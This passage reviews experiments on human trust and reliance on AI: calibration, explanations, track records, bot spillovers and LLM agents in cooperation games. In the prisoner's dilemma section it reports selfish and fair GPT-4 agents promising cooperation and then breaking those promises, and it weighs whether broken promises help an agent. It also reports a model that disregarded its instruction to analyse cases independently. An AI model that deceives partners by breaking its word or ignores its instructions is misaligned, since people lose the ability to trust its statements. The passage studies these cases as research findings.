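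Using the same AI for diagnosis made participants' mistakes less alike. A score for how often they made the same errors fell from 47.1 to 25.7, and the committees gained more from pooling answers. The AI was probably right about many of the cases that most people got wrong, so the remaining errors were more scattered. The committees were simulated, so the experiment can't show what happens when people who have consulted the same AI discuss a case.

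An AI that fails where people would have succeeded has the opposite effect. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, the AI was almost always wrong, and a vote among the people who could consult it would rarely have produced the right answer.

Misplaced trust makes shared errors more dangerous when people treat agreement as confirmation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new kind of influence on forecasters because many of them can privately consult the same source. They may then mistake the resulting consensus for independent support. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) similarly argues that a single person and an AI may agree because both learned from the same literature or data. These arguments identify possible problems but don't measure how often they occur.

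There is some evidence that professionals overlook the overlap between an AI's information and their own. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a 2023 study found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight and treated its information as independent of their own.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake mathematically. In the model, a person and an AI can do better together than either alone only if the AI becomes good enough to help the person before it becomes good enough to replace them. The more their information overlaps, the smaller the range of AI ability in which working together is best.

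### What people carry over from bots to other people

Dealing with a bot can affect how people later deal with each other. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, tested this in two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Each person played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a partner introduced as a bot or a human, then ten rounds with a new partner who really was human.

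The first partner was always a program. It cooperated every time, defected every time, chose at random, or played tit for tat, copying the other player's last move. Because the program followed the same rules under both labels, the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the effect of the partner's behavior.

People who thought their first partner was a bot cooperated less with the human they met next. In the second experiment, their odds of cooperating were 26% lower. If 60% of people would otherwise have cooperated, about 53% would after such an encounter. When both players in a pair have just played with someone they thought was a bot, the chance that both cooperate would fall from 36% to 28%, assuming they choose independently.

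The effect was larger in the first experiment, but in that experiment people who had played with a bot were also more likely to doubt that their next partner was human. The researchers had also paired people from the same condition, so any change in behaviour could reinforce itself. In the second experiment they paired people at random, and the difference in suspicion disappeared.

The first partner's behavior also affected how people played with the next person, by a similar amount whether they thought the first partner was a bot or a human. People who had played with a tit-for-tat or always-cooperative partner cooperated more with the next person than those whose partner had chosen at random. In the second experiment, that benefit disappeared by about the fifth round. After a partner who always defected, cooperation fell a few rounds into the next game and stayed lower.

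Expecting a new human partner to act like the last bot is a mistake similar to the misattribution in the partner selection game. But Harrell and Traeger did not ask people what they expected, and habit or mood could have had the same effect.

The effect of the bot label probably has less to do with trust. People felt less empathy towards a partner introduced as a bot, and those who felt less empathy also cooperated less with the human they met afterwards. This could happen even if they judged the bot's reliability accurately. The evidence that empathy plays a role is weaker than the evidence that the label does, because the researchers did not vary empathy directly. They also adjusted their estimates for how people treated the first partner, which can distort the result because the label had already changed that treatment.

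Cooperative bots can also bring out worse behaviour. *Stigmergic influence of simple bots on human cooperation in digital environments* (Bassanetti, Blanchet and colleagues, 2026) studied a competitive game inspired by online marketplaces, in which players left ratings that others could use. Participants played with either four other people or four bots, and did not know about the bots. The bots were cooperative, neutral, deceptive or designed to get the best result for the group, depending on the condition.

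When the bots were more cooperative, people did better but also left deceptive ratings more often. When the bots were less cooperative, people left helpful or neutral ratings more often, which the researchers see as an effort to keep the ratings informative. People seem to have exploited the reliable ratings rather than misjudged them, so accurate trust would not prevent the deception. The participants who played with bots deceived only bots, but in a mixed group the same ratings would mislead other people.

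### How many bots a network can use

Most of these experiments involve a few players and a short game. To study what happens as bots spread through a larger population, researchers use models that replace people with simple rules. *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems* (Fu, Chen and Christakis, 2026) models people playing the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each person either cooperates with all their neighbours or defects against all of them. From time to time, a person copies a neighbour's behaviour, and is more likely to copy a neighbour who earns more.

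The researchers replaced a random share of the people with bots that never change their behaviour. In the basic model, people play with the bots but don't copy them. Reciprocating bots reward neighbours who cooperate and give nothing to those who defect. Neutral bots give nothing to anyone.

In the simplest version of the game, cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the neighbour *b*. If each person has *k* neighbours, bots make cooperation more common than defection in the long run when their share of the network exceeds

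reciprocating bots: (*ck*/*b* − 1) ÷ (*k* − 1)

neutral bots: (*ck*/*b* − 1) ÷ ((*c*/*b*)(*k* − 1))

With four neighbours, a cost of 2 and a benefit of 7, these shares are about 5% for reciprocating bots and 17% for neutral ones. But in simulations with the same ratio of cost to benefit, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network and declined as their share rose further.

Even neutral bots help, because they separate cooperators from defectors who would exploit them. When there are too many bots, they also separate cooperators from one another. Cooperators then can't form the clusters in which they do well, and defectors have fewer cooperators to copy.

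Nobody in this model has beliefs about anyone else, so the result does not depend on misplaced trust. The model assumes that people treat bots like any other neighbour, but in many experiments people cooperated less with partners they knew were bots. The formulas also assume that earnings only slightly influence whom people copy. Fu, Chen and Christakis extended the simulations to bots that run on language models, but they did not test any of their results with human players. The best share of bots in a real network could therefore be very different.

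### Whether AI can make people fairer

A related model suggests that an AI that insists on fair treatment can do more for fairness than one that is generous to everybody. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models the ultimatum game with 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. Proposers offer either half of the money or a tenth. Lenient receivers accept both offers, and strict receivers accept only the offer of half. People tend to copy higher earners in the same role, including AI agents, whose own strategies stay fixed.

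A proposer who offers half the money keeps the other half every time. One who offers a tenth keeps nine tenths if the receiver accepts and nothing if the receiver refuses. Strict AI receivers, which refuse low offers, therefore make such offers less profitable. Generous AI proposers have much less effect because they make the same good offers to everyone, so lenient receivers have no reason to become strict. The researchers also tried AI proposers that offer half to strict receivers and a tenth to lenient ones, so that strict receivers earn more from them.

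When people almost always copied those who earned more, Song and colleagues found that about 58 strict AI receivers, or 8 of the proposers that reward strictness, were enough to make both human groups fair. Generous proposers alone never succeeded. This ranking makes sense given the payoffs, but the exact numbers deserve caution. With 58 strict AI receivers and 100 lenient humans, a low offer still earns 0.57 on average, more than a fair one. Going by earnings alone, fair offers would earn more than low ones only with more than 80 strict AI receivers, and strictness would earn more than leniency only with more than 25 of the proposers that reward it.

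This result doesn't involve misplaced trust either. The benefit from strict AI receivers depends on proposers making everyone the same offer. Proposers who could recognise the strict machines could offer them half and keep offering human receivers a tenth. Knowing exactly what to expect of each partner would then help the proposers and leave the human receivers no better off.

Real AI systems may not be strict. The version of ChatGPT that Dvorak and colleagues tested accepted smaller offers than people did. In this model, adding receivers that accept smaller offers would make low offers more profitable, so human receivers would get more low offers.

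## Tools that help people judge an AI partner

Groups do worse when their members follow an AI's wrong answers or reject its right ones. Designers have tried to reduce these errors by showing how confident the AI is, explaining its answers, publishing its track record, or having people answer before they see its advice. In trials from 2025 and 2026, most of these tools changed how much people followed the AI but not how well they could tell good advice from bad.

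### What a useful tool has to do

People can make two errors with advice. They can follow it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. A tool helps people judge advice if it reduces either error without increasing the other. Raees and Papangelis likewise treat reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

A tool that only raises or lowers trust can't do this, because people then follow more of everything or less of everything. Suppose every question has two possible answers. The AI is right on a share *a* of them, and people follow a share *R* of its right advice and a share *W* of its wrong advice. Then

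share of correct decisions = *a* × *R* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *W*)

If a tool raises *R* and *W* by the same amount *d*, the share of correct decisions changes by (2*a* − 1) × *d*. With an AI that is right 75% of the time, raising both rates by 10 points increases accuracy by 5 points. The tool looks successful, even though people are no better at spotting errors. With an AI that is right 40% of the time, the same tool would lower accuracy by 2 points.

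Some tools make people reject much more wrong advice but also slightly more right advice. These tools fail the strict test, but they still help people tell right advice from wrong. Whether they improve decisions depends on how often the AI is right.

Warnings have not done well at helping people judge when to rely on AI advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw highlighting on the words the model was unsure about, and some got advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each tool reduced over-reliance in at least some versions, but people generally didn't get better at relying on the AI when they should. In some groups, people became more confident after deciding poorly whether to rely on it.

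### Stated confidence

An AI can show the probability that each answer is correct. Unlike a general warning, this number varies from case to case, so a person could follow the AI when the probability is 95% and think harder when it is 55%. This helps only if the probabilities are accurate and people act on them.

Forecasters call a system calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. This is calibration of the machine's confidence, not of a person's trust. To measure it, researchers sort *n* predictions into groups with similar probabilities and compute

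calibration error = sum over all groups of (*n*<sub>m</sub> ÷ *n*) × |share that came true − average stated probability|

where *n*<sub>m</sub> is the number of predictions in group *m*.

Nizri and colleagues tested whether people act differently when a system is calibrated. In one experiment, 150 people saw 20 rain forecasts each and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people played loan officers, with small bonuses for approving loans that borrowers repaid and refusing loans they didn't repay. The researchers corrected the system's probabilities by comparing them with known outcomes, which cut the calibration error from 8.9 to 0.8 percentage points for rain and from 6.4 to 0.6 for loans.

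The correction barely changed how closely people's decisions tracked the predictions. This may be partly because the original errors were fairly small and people answered on a five-point scale, which left little room to respond to a change of a few points.

People also don't take probabilities at face value. Prospect theory, a model of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how a stated probability *p* feels to people:

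felt probability = *p*<sup>γ</sup> ÷ (*p*<sup>γ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>1/γ</sup>

Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an earlier estimate for Americans. At that value, a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and 10% feels like about 17%. For a true 80% to feel like 80%, the system has to display about 91%. The researchers' approximate formula gives 94%, which is slightly too high.

When the researchers calibrated the probabilities and then exaggerated them in this way, people's decisions followed the predictions more closely than with calibration alone, in both experiments. But they did not report how often people acted on predictions that turned out wrong, so people may just have relied on the predictions more. Exaggeration also makes the displayed probabilities inaccurate. A user who keeps records will find that events forecast at 94% happen only 80% of the time, and may conclude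 that the system is overconfident.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, counted both how often people rejected the AI's right answers and how often they failed to correct its wrong ones. They gave 100 people ten visual puzzles, each a grid of shapes with one piece missing. By design, the AI was right on six and wrong on four. People who saw the AI's probability for every option accepted 76% of its right answers and corrected 38% of its wrong ones. Those who got a written explanation instead accepted 84% and corrected only 16%. With 20 people per group, these differences could be due to chance.

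People seem not to have used all the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues calculated how well a simple rule would have done. The rule accepts the AI's answer when its first choice is well ahead of its second, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. It would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the probabilities. The rule might do less well on new puzzles, because the researchers applied it to answers they already had.

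### Explanations

In a recent test, people shown explanations accepted more of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, judged each price from the car's photographs and technical details, and was right on 75% of the listings. Some participants also saw an explanation, and some saw two further verdicts, one based on the photographs alone and one on the details alone.

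| What people saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 56% | 62% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 63% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 64% |
| With separate verdicts, each explained | 77% | 65% | 67% |

Between the first and last rows, people came to follow right advice about 10 percentage points more often and wrong advice about 8 points more often. By the formula above, a 9-point rise in both would have added 4.5 points of accuracy, most of the 5 points they gained. Anyone who always copied the AI would have scored 75%.

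Explanations had a slightly better effect than separate verdicts. Averaged over both versions of the display, people followed 75% of right advice with explanations and 70% without them. For wrong advice, the shares were 62% and 60%. The increase for wrong advice could be due to chance, but so could the difference between the two increases, so the experiment doesn't show that explanations helped people find errors.

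The separate verdicts increased reliance when they agreed and made no difference when they conflicted. Mishra and colleagues had selected cars for which the AI was right equally often in both cases, so agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right. Participants didn't know this. With a real system, agreement between two sources is often a good sign, so their response may be sensible outside this experiment.

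Explanations worked much better on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten questions each, along with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was again right on six.

| What people saw besides the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Explanation by the AI | 89% | 48% | 73% |
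| Explanation by an expert | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Probability of each option | 55% | 35% | 47% |

People who read the AI's explanations made fewer errors of both kinds and scored 73%, compared with 60% for the AI alone. Their gain in accuracy is statistically clear despite the small groups. The gain in corrections is less certain because Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for both gains, probably by mistake.

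The result was probably better because readers can check an argument about a logic question. The whole problem is on the page, so they can find a bad step. An explanation of a car's price rests on market knowledge that many readers don't have, and a description of a visual pattern is hard to compare with the picture. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people's reliance depends more on whether they can verify a claim than on whether it comes with an explanation.

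In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions. Such software would not catch a wrong answer with a consistent explanation.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments with 301 people in which longer explanations made them more confident in the AI's answers but no better at telling which were correct. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), 752 people screened job applicants with the help of a language model. Those who saw its reasoning trusted it more but made less use of additional information that only they had.

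### Answering before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's advice first may start from it and not consider other answers. Designers have therefore tried showing the AI's answer only after people commit to their own or ask for help.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this in three experiments where people decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right on 92.5% of the pairs. In the usual version, its verdict appeared with the photographs. In two experiments, people could instead request the verdict or a similarity score. In the third, they first answered alone, then saw the AI's verdict only if it contradicted their answer.

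None of the delayed versions clearly improved accuracy. People who had already answered followed the AI less when it disagreed with them, so they avoided some of its errors but also rejected more of its correct advice. They followed it more when they had requested a verdict, perhaps because they asked when they were unsure.

The AI was right on 37 of every 40 pairs and wrong on 3, so making people more cautious about all its advice can easily lead to more errors. If a tool makes people reject right advice more often, it has to reduce how often they follow wrong advice by about 12 times as many percentage points just to keep overall accuracy the same. With an AI that is right 60% of the time, the factor is only 1.5.

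Answering before seeing the AI's advice doesn't reliably protect experts from wrong advice either. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had dermatologists classify 24 cases alone and then revise their answers with AI advice. Their accuracy rose by 3 points where the advice was right and fell by 7 where it was wrong. The study had no group that saw the advice immediately, so answering first may still have reduced the harm from wrong advice.

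The order in which the doctor and the AI give their opinions also affects the AI. In the trial reported in *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 doctors worked through difficult diagnoses with a version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's opinion first, while others wrote their own and then gave it to the AI. Doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored before they consulted the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 9 points higher.

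Everett and colleagues instructed the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but it apparently didn't. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, its list contained all three diagnoses from a comparable doctor only 3% of the time. A doctor who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may therefore be seeing their own answer repeated. Software could avoid this by storing the AI's answer before showing it the doctor's.

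Another approach is to interrupt people with questions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several of these prompts in AI-assisted writing. People missed the fewest AI errors with a prompt about assumptions and the most with a "what if" prompt, so the choice of question may matter. But neither prompt differed clearly from having no prompt, so the evidence doesn't show that asking a question helps.

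### Published track records

People are much better at learning how reliable an adviser is when they find out the right answers. A published record of how the adviser did for others could spare them the wait for those answers.

Stated accuracy rates affect how much people follow an AI. In a 2024 experiment, Kokje and colleagues told participants different accuracy rates for the same face-matching AI. Participants followed it more when the stated rate was higher, although its real accuracy never changed. A published record is therefore useful only if it is reported honestly.

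Even a good record may not persuade people to rely on an AI enough. In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles after learning that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They scored 37% alone and 50% after seeing its answers. If the AI was about as accurate on these puzzles, they would have scored far higher by copying it. Reading an explanation afterwards raised their confidence but not their accuracy, which was 49%.

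A single overall accuracy figure also can't help people decide which answers to reject, because it is the same for every question. A separate figure for each type of task could help. Suppose an AI is right on 95% of translation questions and 57% of legal ones, which averages 76% if the two are equally common. Someone who is right 70% of the time on both and knows only the AI's average should always follow it, and will score 76%. If they know both figures, they can follow the AI on translation and use their own answers to legal questions, which gives 82.5%.

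They would then ignore some correct legal advice, so the record doesn't pass the strict test. But they would also avoid 43 of every 48 wrong answers, all of them legal, while still following 95 of every 152 correct ones. The experiments with stated accuracy rates didn't break the figures down this way, so we don't yet know whether people would use such a breakdown well.

Records also go out of date quickly when models improve as fast as they have on the Remote Labor Index. A useful record therefore includes the model's version and the test date as well as the type of task.

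### A visible check on an expert's work

Many people encounter AI through a professional who uses it. A client usually can't judge the professional's advice, but might be reassured to see that an AI checks it.

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* with 157 people who played students planning courses with a human adviser. In half the versions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course choice. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI to check the plan, or worked alongside an AI that flagged the problem automatically. Every student ended up with a valid schedule, and nobody could check it independently.

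Afterwards, participants said how likely they were to use the same adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| | No mistake | Mistake, later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser without AI | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| Adviser asks the AI to check | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI checks automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The mistake clearly lowered trust in the adviser. The drop was smallest when the AI checked automatically, but the differences between the three versions could be due to chance. Catching the mistake did not measurably increase trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues conclude that clients still hold the human expert responsible even when the AI visibly shapes the result.

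This asymmetry is not necessarily an error. In the simple count used earlier, someone who expects 80% reliability, and gives that expectation the weight of ten past cases, should lower it to 73% after one failure and raise it to only 82% after one success. A 2-point rise would be too small to detect in a study of this size. The AI was also never wrong, and participants didn't see how it had reached its verdict, so they had little to judge it by.

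A caught mistake is also a reason to trust the adviser and the AI together slightly less. If the AI catches 90% of mistakes, uncaught mistakes reach the client in 1% of cases when the adviser errs in 10% of them, and in 3% when the adviser errs in 30%. How the client should respond depends on how many mistakes the AI misses, which the client can't learn from one successful correction. The study measured ratings and intentions, and participants never had to accept or reject doubtful advice, so it can't show whether a visible check helps people make that choice.

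### AI help in choosing a human collaborator

People choosing a collaborator often give too much weight to traits that matter little for the task. In particular, they tend to overvalue trustworthiness and undervalue competence, even when the work mainly requires competence. In *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection*, Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues (2026) studied whether people would let an AI redirect their choice of partner.

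The 397 British participants described the human partner they wanted for each of two tasks. In the trust task, each player had 10 units worth 50p each and could send any number to the other, and the units sent grew by 20%. Two players who sent everything ended up with 12 units each, but a player who sent everything to a selfish partner was left with nothing. In the competence task, the partners had the same interests and earned money by solving abstract puzzles.

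For each task, participants gave weights to four traits: trustworthiness, competence, sociability and attractiveness. They then received either recommended weights, recommended weights with an explanation, or a "knowledge nudge", which described what mattered for the task without suggesting numbers. ChatGPT-5 mini wrote all of this help, and participants could revise their weights after reading it.

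Most people did not follow the aid. These are the shares who did:

| | Recommended weights | Weights with explanation | Knowledge nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust task | 29% | 30% | 33% |
| Competence task | 27% | 33% | 44% |

The paper reports 32% for the nudge in the trust task, but its figures for that group add up to only 97%, so the table uses a corrected value. The kind of help made a statistically clear difference only in the competence task.

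Even that difference may come from how the researchers measured reliance. For the two groups with recommended weights, they counted a person as following the aid only if the cosine similarity between the AI's weights and the person's final weights was at least 0.978, where 1 means identical proportions. Suppose the AI recommends 50 for trustworthiness, 25 for competence, 20 for sociability and 5 for attractiveness, and someone changes their weights from 25, 35, 30 and 10 to 40, 35, 20 and 5. They have moved more than halfway to the recommendation on trustworthiness and matched it on sociability and attractiveness. Their similarity rises from 0.87 to 0.97, which is below the threshold, so they count as not having followed the aid.

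In the nudge group, people counted as following the aid if their final ranking of the traits largely matched the AI's, with the most relevant trait first. That may be an easier standard, and someone could meet it without changing anything. The figures therefore don't show that nudges work better or that most people ignored the other aids.

Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues analysed reliance on the aids but did not report whether the aids improved anyone's choice of partner or earnings. Participants went on to do each task with a partner described as fitting their profile, whose responses came from real people in an earlier study. There was some room for improvement, since only 63% recognised that competence mattered most in one task, while 78% correctly said that trustworthiness mattered most in the other, the trust task.

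People also need to trust the aid itself the right amount. The recommended weights summarised ten answers from a language model, and nobody established that they were the best weights for either task, so people who kept their own weights may have been too suspicious or may have been right. Average trust in the AI was 4.8 out of 7 with recommendations alone and 5.7 with nudges, but these ratings were only weakly related to whether people followed its recommendations.

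People would also have to judge when to trust an aid for choosing between human and AI partners. In Jiang and colleagues' partner selection game, advice to pick the candidate with the longer message would have helped selectors only if they believed it, and they would have needed to stop believing it once candidates learned to write longer messages.

### Most tools need known outcomes

Correcting a system's stated confidence requires past cases with known results, and so does compiling a track record. Nizri and colleagues had such cases because weather stations record rain and lenders record defaults. Even lending records are incomplete, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

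When results are missing, people often use expert opinion. Mishra and colleagues relied on three car experts to decide which prices were reasonable. Expert opinion becomes misleading if the experts have already seen the AI's answer. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* discusses a study of 102,059 online consultations in which doctors chose a diagnosis from the AI's list 84% of the time. The doctors could see the list, so that figure measures agreement rather than accuracy. If they accepted more of the AI's mistakes, the figure would rise and the AI would appear more accurate.

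Compiling an AI's accuracy rate or checking its stated confidence requires knowing the right answers, which people may never learn for personal decisions such as a change of career. People can judge an AI's explanation without knowing the outcome, but explanations are least useful to those who know too little about the subject to find the mistakes in them.

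## How the AI's own conduct and appearance change trust

Explanations and track records give people more information about an AI without changing the AI itself. Designers can also change its conduct, for instance by making it keep its promises, which changes how reliable it is. Changing only its name, voice or face may raise or lower people's trust without affecting its reliability.

Suppose people expect 14 points back from an AI that returns 19, a belief error of −5. A friendly name that raised their expectation to 18 would reduce the error to −1. But if the AI returned only 5 points, the same name would increase the error from +9 to +13. A change in appearance that raises trust can make it more accurate only if people trusted the AI too little before.

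People don't always treat an AI better when it behaves better. In one large experiment, they cooperated less with an AI that always cooperated than with one that sometimes broke its word.

### Cooperative, selfish and fair agents

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, had 1,152 students in China play the prisoner's dilemma with humans or AI agents. They played ten rounds, each with a new anonymous partner. The two players sent each other two messages and then chose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, they got 70 points each, and if both defected, they got 40 each. If only one cooperated, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

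The agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and differed only in the character they were told to play. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), includes the instructions. Cooperative agents were told to care about both players' payoffs and help their partner. Selfish agents were told to care only about their own payoff. Fair agents were told to value fairness and their partner's interests, but to put their own interests first. The researchers did not tell any agent when to cooperate or whether to keep a promise.

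Half the participants knew whether they were playing with humans or "intelligent machines", and the others knew only that their partners could be either. The pattern was similar in both halves. These are the results for participants who knew:

| Partner | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements the AI broke | People's cooperation, compared with human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | about 80% | – | – |
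| Fair agent | 87.5% | about 10% | 0.11 standard deviations lower |
| Cooperative agent | about 81% | almost none | 0.52 lower |
| Selfish agent | about 80% | about 72% | 0.97 lower |

The approximate percentages follow from the effect sizes Wang and colleagues report. Only the fair agents drew about as much cooperation as humans did. The small remaining gap could easily be chance, but with 144 people in each condition, the real penalty could also be as large as about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers ran only 16 sessions for the eight conditions, so differences between campuses or dates may have affected the results.

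The agents' messages were a poor guide to what they would do. Selfish agents declared an intention to cooperate 99.4% of the time, and people reached agreements with them about as often as with humans. Someone who met all three kinds of agent equally often and couldn't tell them apart would see them keep about 73% of their agreements. If that person expected the same rate from every agent, they would overtrust the selfish ones by about 45 percentage points and undertrust the cooperative ones by about 27.

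People broke promises to fair agents more often than promises to humans, so part of the machine penalty remained. But they reached more agreements with fair agents, which probably helped make up for it.

### Why always cooperating was not enough

After the last round, participants guessed how often other participants had cooperated, with a bonus for correct guesses. Those who had played with fair agents guessed highest, and those who had played with selfish agents guessed low. Among those who had played with cooperative agents, some guessed high and others low. Wang and colleagues conclude that fair agents made cooperation look normal, while cooperative agents left people divided between returning a favour and exploiting it. They suggest that people responded well to fair agents because those agents behaved more like humans, who are willing to cooperate but stop when others don't.

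People cooperated less with the cooperative agents even though they rated them as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, so a lack of trust doesn't explain the difference. The agents did almost always cooperate, but knowing that a partner will cooperate also makes it safe to exploit them, especially when the two will never meet again.

Exploiting an agent can hurt whoever it represents. An agent that always cooperates earns an average of 10 + 60*q* points a round, where *q* is the share of rounds in which people cooperate with it. This is more than the 40 points from mutual defection only if people cooperate more than half the time.

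The evidence that fair agents created a norm of cooperation is weaker. People often assume that others act as they do, so cooperating may have raised participants' guesses about how much others cooperated, rather than higher guesses leading them to cooperate. Guesses may also have been higher with fair agents than in human pairs because participants who played with agents never saw another participant's choices, while those in human pairs saw how often people defected.

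### Whether breaking promises helps

Wang and colleagues also related each person's cooperation to how often the agents had broken promises to that person. If *x* is the share of promises broken, their curve, read as a standard logistic model, is

log-odds of cooperating = constant + 2.87*x* − 9.65*x*² + 5.96*x*³

People cooperate most with agents that break about 18% of their promises. Someone who would cooperate 50% of the time with an agent that broke no promises would cooperate only slightly more, about 56% of the time, with one that broke 18%. If agents break more than about 39% of their promises, people cooperate with them less than with agents that break none.

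The rise at the start of the curve does not show that an agent gains by breaking promises, because it largely compares two kinds of agent that also differed in other ways. Cooperative agents broke almost no promises, so nearly all of them are at the zero end of the curve, while most agents that broke a few promises are fair agents. Participants also judged the two differently on intelligence, for example, rating cooperative agents as less intelligent than humans and fair agents as about equal to humans.

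The agents may also have been reacting to the people they played with. Judging by their written reasoning, fair agents broke promises mainly to avoid risk or an unequal result, which suggests that they defected when they doubted the other player. The researchers used 144 agents per condition, apparently one for each participant, and told the agents to consider past results. So if a participant cheated an agent in an early round, the agent could have become more cautious with that person later.

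Broken promises also increase the financial incentive to defect. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, defecting earns 30 − 20*p* points more than cooperating. This advantage is 10 points against a partner who always cooperates and 12 against one who does so 90% of the time. Any benefit from broken promises would therefore have to come from how people see the agent.

If fair agents broke 10% of their promises, about four in ten would have kept every promise over the ten rounds. Comparing these agents with the other fair agents would remove the differences in character, but the agents might still have been reacting to people. A better test would give all agents the same character and messages, and make a random half of them break a few promises. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are correlational. Their comparison between the three characters is stronger evidence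 than the curve because they controlled the characters.

### Partners that keep their word

Other experiments show that an AI can get people to cooperate while keeping its own promises. In a prisoner's dilemma reported in *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of people cooperated when their partner repeatedly proposed cooperation and kept its commitment. It made no difference whether the partner was an AI or a human.

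Anwar and Georgalos found even more cooperation with GPT-5.2 once people could chat with it. When cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in 82% of cases with a single chat before each game, and in 95% with a chat before every round. Participants who chatted before every round also seemed less guarded with the AI than with other people. Based on their choices, an estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% with a human. That difference could be due to chance, and unconditional cooperation is hard to distinguish from conditional cooperation when few players defect.

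The same two players met repeatedly within each game, so GPT-5.2 could punish a player who defected. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 7 points, but each later round of mutual defection left them 13 points worse off than mutual cooperation. Without chat, the AI punished almost every defection, for 2.4 rounds on average, so a defector would lose about 31 points in later rounds. Yet people without chat cooperated only half the time. With chat, the AI could announce its rule in advance, and when it did, the rule was nearly always to return cooperation and punish defection.

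Designers who want an agent to protect itself could therefore have it make conditional promises, such as "I'll cooperate as long as you do". The agent can then stop cooperating after a defection without breaking its word. This works best when the two sides interact repeatedly. In a single round where both choose at once, the agent can't check whether the other side has met the condition.

Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, found that people in repeated trust games initially preferred neither humans nor AI, but came to trust AI more and were more tolerant of its uncooperative acts. If this holds more widely, an AI could recover from an occasional lapse, but people might also be slow to stop trusting one that had become unreliable.

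### Why steady generosity won in partner choice

In the partner selection game, selectors came to prefer the generous AI candidates when labels identified them. Always cooperating worked less well for Wang and colleagues' agents, because people can benefit from a generous partner in different ways in the two games.

People choosing a partner benefit from a generous candidate only if they pick it, and they have no chance to cheat it. In the prisoner's dilemma, people benefit from the agent's cooperation whether or not they cooperate, and they earn more by defecting.

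The games also measure different things. Wang and colleagues assigned the partners, so their experiment shows how people treat a partner they already have. A self-interested participant who could choose would have picked the always-cooperative agent, which guarantees at least 70 points. That agent could attract the most partners and still earn little from each.

The best conduct for an AI therefore depends on its role. An adviser or service provider that people can drop at any time has good reason to be reliably generous and keep its promises. An agent that negotiates for someone also needs a way to respond when the other side takes advantage of it.

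### Giving an adviser a name

An AI's appearance is easier to change than its conduct, and an unreliable AI can be given a new appearance as easily as a reliable one. *The Trusted Partner for financial decision making*, by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky, reports the experiments that compared AI with romantic partners as investment advisers. According to *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* (Dolan, 2026), one of them tested whether a name makes people more willing to take an AI's advice.

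In one study, 298 people in relationships imagined investing money. They chose between a safer fund and a riskier one, then received advice to switch to the other. The advice came from their romantic partner, an unnamed automated adviser or an automated adviser called "Alex". People were more willing to follow Alex than the unnamed adviser, and about as willing to follow Alex as their partner. The name seems to have worked mainly by making people feel more cared for by the adviser.

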